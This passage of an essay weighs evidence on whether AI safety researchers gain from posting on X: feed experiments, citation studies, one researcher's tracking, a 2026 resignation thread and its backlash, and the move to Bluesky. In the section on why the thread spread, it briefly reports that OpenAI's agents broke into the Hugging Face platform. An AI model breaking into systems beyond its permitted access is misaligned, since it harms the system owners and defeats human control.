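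Users who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 100, with a 95 per cent range of 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder, with a range of 0.17 to 4.79. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist in Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that a shift of this size might look small but is roughly what normally happens in three years. That comparison makes the effect sound somewhat larger than it is, because the normal change is less than one degree a year. The last measurement was taken the day after the experiment ended, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasted.

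The effect on mood was clearer but brief. In short surveys inside the feed, users who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more reported increases of about the same size. The survey after the experiment showed no significant difference in emotions.

These findings are compatible with Gauthier and colleagues finding no effect on affective polarization. Gauthier and colleagues switched the whole feed, which changes many things at once, including the amount of entertainment, while Piccardi and colleagues altered only the posts most likely to cause dislike. The content of the posts a user reads on X may matter more than whether an algorithm ranked them.

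A feed full of machine-learning papers would contain few such posts. Piccardi and colleagues excluded users whose feeds were less than 5 per cent political, about a quarter of those they screened, and some AI researchers would surely have been among them. A researcher who follows the fights over AI regulation is more like the people they studied.

None of these experiments measured how well people reason, so Showell's claim that Twitter makes its users' thinking short, vague and combative remains untested. A fair test would randomly assign researchers to use X or stay off it for perhaps a year, then have judges who did not know the assignments grade their work. Grades would vary widely between researchers, as citation counts do between papers, so a field as small as AI safety might not have enough volunteers for the test to detect anything but a very large effect.

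## What has been observed on the platform

Several records from X cover AI researchers, whom the randomised trials did not include. Without random assignment, though, it is harder to tell how much of what happened was due to X.

### AI papers that large accounts shared

Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, looked for X accounts that regularly share other people's new AI papers with a large audience. Only AK's and Aran Komatsuzaki's accounts met their criteria. Between December 2018 and October 2023, AK posted 9,171 papers and Komatsuzaki posted 1,273. They found a comparable unshared paper for 6,890 of the papers AK posted and 955 of those Komatsuzaki posted.

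The papers in each pair had to be free to read and come from the same year and the same conference or journal. They also had to be in the same broad bands for number of authors and for the authors' earlier success, measured by citations and h-index (an author with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each). The researchers then used software to choose pairs whose titles and abstracts were as close in topic as possible. For example, they matched a paper on whether language models can detect when they are inventing references with one on finding evidence to check a model's answers.

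The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, against 14 for their controls. For Komatsuzaki the medians were 31 and 12. Weissburg and colleagues summarise this as two to three times as many citations, which is right for Komatsuzaki but a little high for AK, whose ratio is about 1.7. Komatsuzaki's larger gap also can't be attributed to Komatsuzaki alone, because AK posted 65 per cent of the same papers.

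These gaps are many times larger than the 7 to 12 per cent that Branch and colleagues measured when they chose papers at random. The AI audience on X may account for some of the difference. But AK and Komatsuzaki choose what to post, and are presumably good at spotting papers that other researchers will want to use. Matching removes only measured differences. The researchers could not match on authors' institutions because the data were too patchy, so a paper from a famous lab may be matched with one from an obscure lab.

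Weissburg and colleagues tried to deal with this in two ways. They compared conference review scores for the 939 pairs that had them and found no significant difference in quality. They then used those scores to correct the citation gap, assuming that whatever led the two accounts to share a paper would also show up in its reviews. Before the correction, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely than controls to be in the more-cited half, and the correction reduced this difference but did not eliminate it.

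I would not put much weight on the correction. Reviewers reward careful work, while other researchers cite whatever they can build on, so a paper with a useful dataset may be cited heavily despite mediocre reviews. The researchers themselves acknowledge that they cannot establish cause without a randomised trial.

The study also did not examine what happens when authors announce their own papers, although most safety researchers are deciding whether to do that. It found that half the shared papers appeared on one of the two accounts within 24 hours of going online, and 95 per cent within a week. An author who hopes one of these accounts will share a paper should have the thread ready on the day the paper comes out.

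### One researcher's spreadsheet

Jason Wei, an AI researcher who moved from Google to OpenAI, tracked his own posts and published the results in *Observations from tracking Twitter*. He started in February 2022 with 378 followers and finished in May 2023 with about 23,600. For each of 83 posts he had put some thought into, he recorded the likes and the number of followers gained in the next 24 hours. He left out replies and spontaneous quote posts.

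| Wei's post | New followers in 24 hours | Likes |
|---|---|---|
| Joining OpenAI | 3,500 | 3,300 |
| Becoming a research scientist at Google | 1,300 | 1,700 |
| New year's resolution for 2023 | 412 | 631 |
| Chinese proverbs applied to AI | 289 | 2,200 |
| Meme about prompting | 85 | 1,200 |
| Joke about Mountain View | 64 | 904 |

News about his career gained him the most followers. Jokes could get plenty of likes without gaining him many followers. The ten posts that gained him the most followers brought in 8,100, about a third of his final total. His forecasts of how well each post would do were barely useful.

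He also found that quadrupling his followers did not come close to quadrupling his likes. A larger following did mean that people kept finding him when he wasn't posting. As he grew from 16,100 to 23,500 followers, 61 per cent of his new followers came when he hadn't posted recently.

Wei's record is more useful than most testimony because he wrote the numbers down as he went, but it describes one person in an unusual position. He was first author on a 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to write out its reasoning) that became famous during those months, and ChatGPT brought many new people to the subject halfway through. He would probably have gained followers with far less effort. He counted followers and likes, so the spreadsheet does not show whether X brought him collaborators, better ideas or the job at OpenAI.

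Wei eventually stopped tracking. He had noticed his free moments filling up with thoughts about jokes and clever posts that would get likes, and he decided that trying to maximise likes and followers was the wrong approach. He had experienced something close to the loop of approval-seeking that Showell warned about. He stayed on the site but decided to look at the numbers less and post things he thought were insightful.

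### The Coxon thread

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, and that AI's own developers sincerely thought it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares vested.

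Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then backed him on X, writing "Jacob is correct here" and adding that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, posted his own thread, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). Marks said he was speaking for himself, explained why companies keep building AI despite their fears, and described current safety techniques as "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

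By the next day the first post had over 115 million views. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blogger's chronology of the affair, put the count at 169 million by September 13. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, which came with much the same warning, had drawn 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 had drawn about 1 million, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

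Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Sam Altman and Elon Musk also endorsed the idea of pacing AI development.

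The thread's effect is less clear. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. As paddo points out, Senator Bernie Sanders was already drafting a bill to pause AI. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had also signed a letter in July asking the government to support tools for slowing development. The thread seems to have brought an existing argument into public view very quickly, which is an achievement.

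Coxon's thread is a limited guide for safety researchers. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and not on safety, and his thread announced a resignation and contained no research. It shows what reach is possible on X, but such reach is rare. Its first post had more than 50,000 times as many views as the average post in Branch and colleagues' trial.

That view count is also for the first post only. Presumably far fewer people read the sixth, in which Coxon wrote that he was optimistic about the potential for coordination and that agreements between American labs had become more feasible.

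Hubinger's part is more instructive because he is a safety researcher and was stating a view that many of his colleagues had discussed for years. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people treated his post as either a communications blunder or fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale. Inside a lab, a 10 per cent estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Most other people hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety put the odds of a crash at one in ten. Marks gave his reasons and caveats, but Axios quoted Hubinger's number and not Marks.

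### Why this thread spread

In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that earlier warnings about AI failed to spread because the public was not yet receptive. In his account, this changed during 2026, as OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and AI produced major results in mathematics. More people outside the industry had begun to think they should care about AI, and he considers fear the simplest story to tell them. Lambert has no obvious reason to overstate the thread's effect, since he thinks complete extinction is too improbable to be worth discussing.

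Coxon also had help. He had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal, which appeared 18 minutes before the thread, and three AI policy accounts quoted the thread within 15 minutes. Lambert suspects that Coxon had asked safety advocacy groups for support beforehand, and calls this normal practice. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the veteran AI researcher Ben Goertzel is much harsher. He argues that Coxon belonged to an organised ideological network before he joined either lab, and that the thread was part of the network's media strategy, though he accepts that the fear seems heartfelt. Both could be partly right, but press exclusives and support from a few friendly accounts are common, and they have not given other campaigns 169 million views.

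There are other explanations. paddo credits the replies, in which colleagues who still worked at the labs agreed publicly, making one man's claim something closer to a disclosure. This is plausible, though some of them may have spoken up because the thread was already spreading. Lichtenberg points to public anger about data centres, which polls show turning into majority opposition in February and March 2026, around the time of Sharma's resignation. He also suggests a possible cascade, in which people share or believe something largely because they see that others have. A cascade can start through an accident of timing and can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one.

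I find Lambert's account the most convincing of these, but he wrote it two days after the event. If Sharma's thread had spread widely in February, someone would have found favorable conditions then too. A researcher cannot easily tell before posting whether the conditions are right.

### The backlash

The thread also brought a wave of hostility towards people who warn about AI. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), an analysis for the publication Model Republic, Tyler Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts spreading the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. Some called effective altruism a "doomer cult", some tied AI safety to the "woke left", and others attacked METR, an organisation that tests AI models. All nine existed before Coxon's resignation, and each became much more common immediately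 after it.

According to Johnston, much of the activity came from an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the AI industry or the White House. He names the political groups Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the All-In podcast. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism". But Johnston also found heavy posting by people with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who see fears about AI as industry hype.

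Johnston is a party to this dispute. He founded The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group that has relied on grants, according to his profile on the funding site Manifund. In April he had written Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, which linked an AI-generated news site attacking the industry's critics to a super PAC (a political fund that can raise unlimited money) backed by OpenAI figures. The accounts he describes claimed that safety advocates were the ones running a paid influence campaign. Johnston acknowledges that many well-funded groups are trying to get their message about AI risk to the public.

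Both sides have money. Leading the Future began with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others, but by October 2026 the safety PACs had become a major funding force, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

Johnston searched for attacks and then looked at who was making them, so his collection can't show what share of the reaction was hostile. All AI topics were getting more posts that week, so attacks would have risen somewhat anyway. Accounts that share an employer or a donor may also post the same argument without anyone telling them to. His figures are good evidence that the attacks grew and that politically connected accounts took part, but much weaker evidence of a coordinated campaign.

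Safety researchers may find the treatment of METR the most worrying part. Johnston thinks Amodei's essay, rather than anything METR had posted, probably drew attention to the organization. If so, staying quiet on X would not have kept METR out of the quarrel. But individuals who post do seem more exposed. Lambert describes several factions scrutinizing Coxon's account data and personal life.

### Who has left for Bluesky

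Quelle, Denker and colleagues tracked 300,000 academic Twitter users from 2023 to early 2025 and found that 18 per cent had moved to Bluesky (*Why Academics Are Leaving Twitter for Bluesky*, 2025). The rate differed sharply between disciplines. Academics were much more likely to move when people they read had moved than when people who read them had. Those who rebuilt more of their old network on Bluesky were more active there.

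In *Scientists no longer find Twitter professionally useful, and have switched to Bluesky*, Shiffman and Wester (2025) surveyed more than 800 people working in science and science communication. Respondents rated Bluesky as the better site for the professional benefits they had once got from Twitter. Shiffman had himself posted papers on Twitter for Branch and colleagues' citation trial. But people with strong feelings about leaving Twitter are more likely to answer such a survey, and it recorded their opinions rather than how many readers or jobs they found on either site.

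Neither result can be applied to AI researchers. The best evidence on them is journalism. Axios reported in September 2026 that X had stayed relevant by becoming more of a niche site focused on AI. Among industry leaders, Mark Zuckerberg had resumed posting after years of near silence, and Apple's new chief executive, John Ternus, had joined. This evidence is a list of prominent names, not a count, so it could easily miss a few hundred university researchers who left quietly.

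Quelle and colleagues' finding about whom academics follow suggests why the two groups might differ. If people leave when their sources leave, an ecologist whose colleagues have gone has little reason to stay, while a safety researcher who wants to read lab employees still has to look on X. Someone who mainly wants to reach policy scholars or academics outside AI might do better to check where those people now post.

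### How people feel while using it

*Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being…* (Oldemburgo de Mello, Cheung and Inzlicht, 2024) reports on a survey of 252 American users, who answered questions five times a day for a week. When people had used Twitter in the previous half hour, they reported lower well-being, more outrage and more political polarization than at other times. They also reported a stronger sense of belonging, which helps explain why they kept coming back.

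The researchers compared each person mainly with themselves, so the pattern can't be explained just by unhappy people using Twitter more. It could still arise because people open the app when they are bored, annoyed or upset by a news story. The randomised experiment by Piccardi and colleagues makes some effect on anger more believable, but it covered only hostile political posts. Half-hourly changes in mood are also weak evidence about whether a year on X makes anyone a worse researcher.

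Passive use, such as scrolling, was associated with lower well-being. Looking for information was associated with more outrage, and interacting with others was associated with a greater sense of belonging. A safety researcher who opens X every morning to keep up with the news is mostly scrolling and looking for information.
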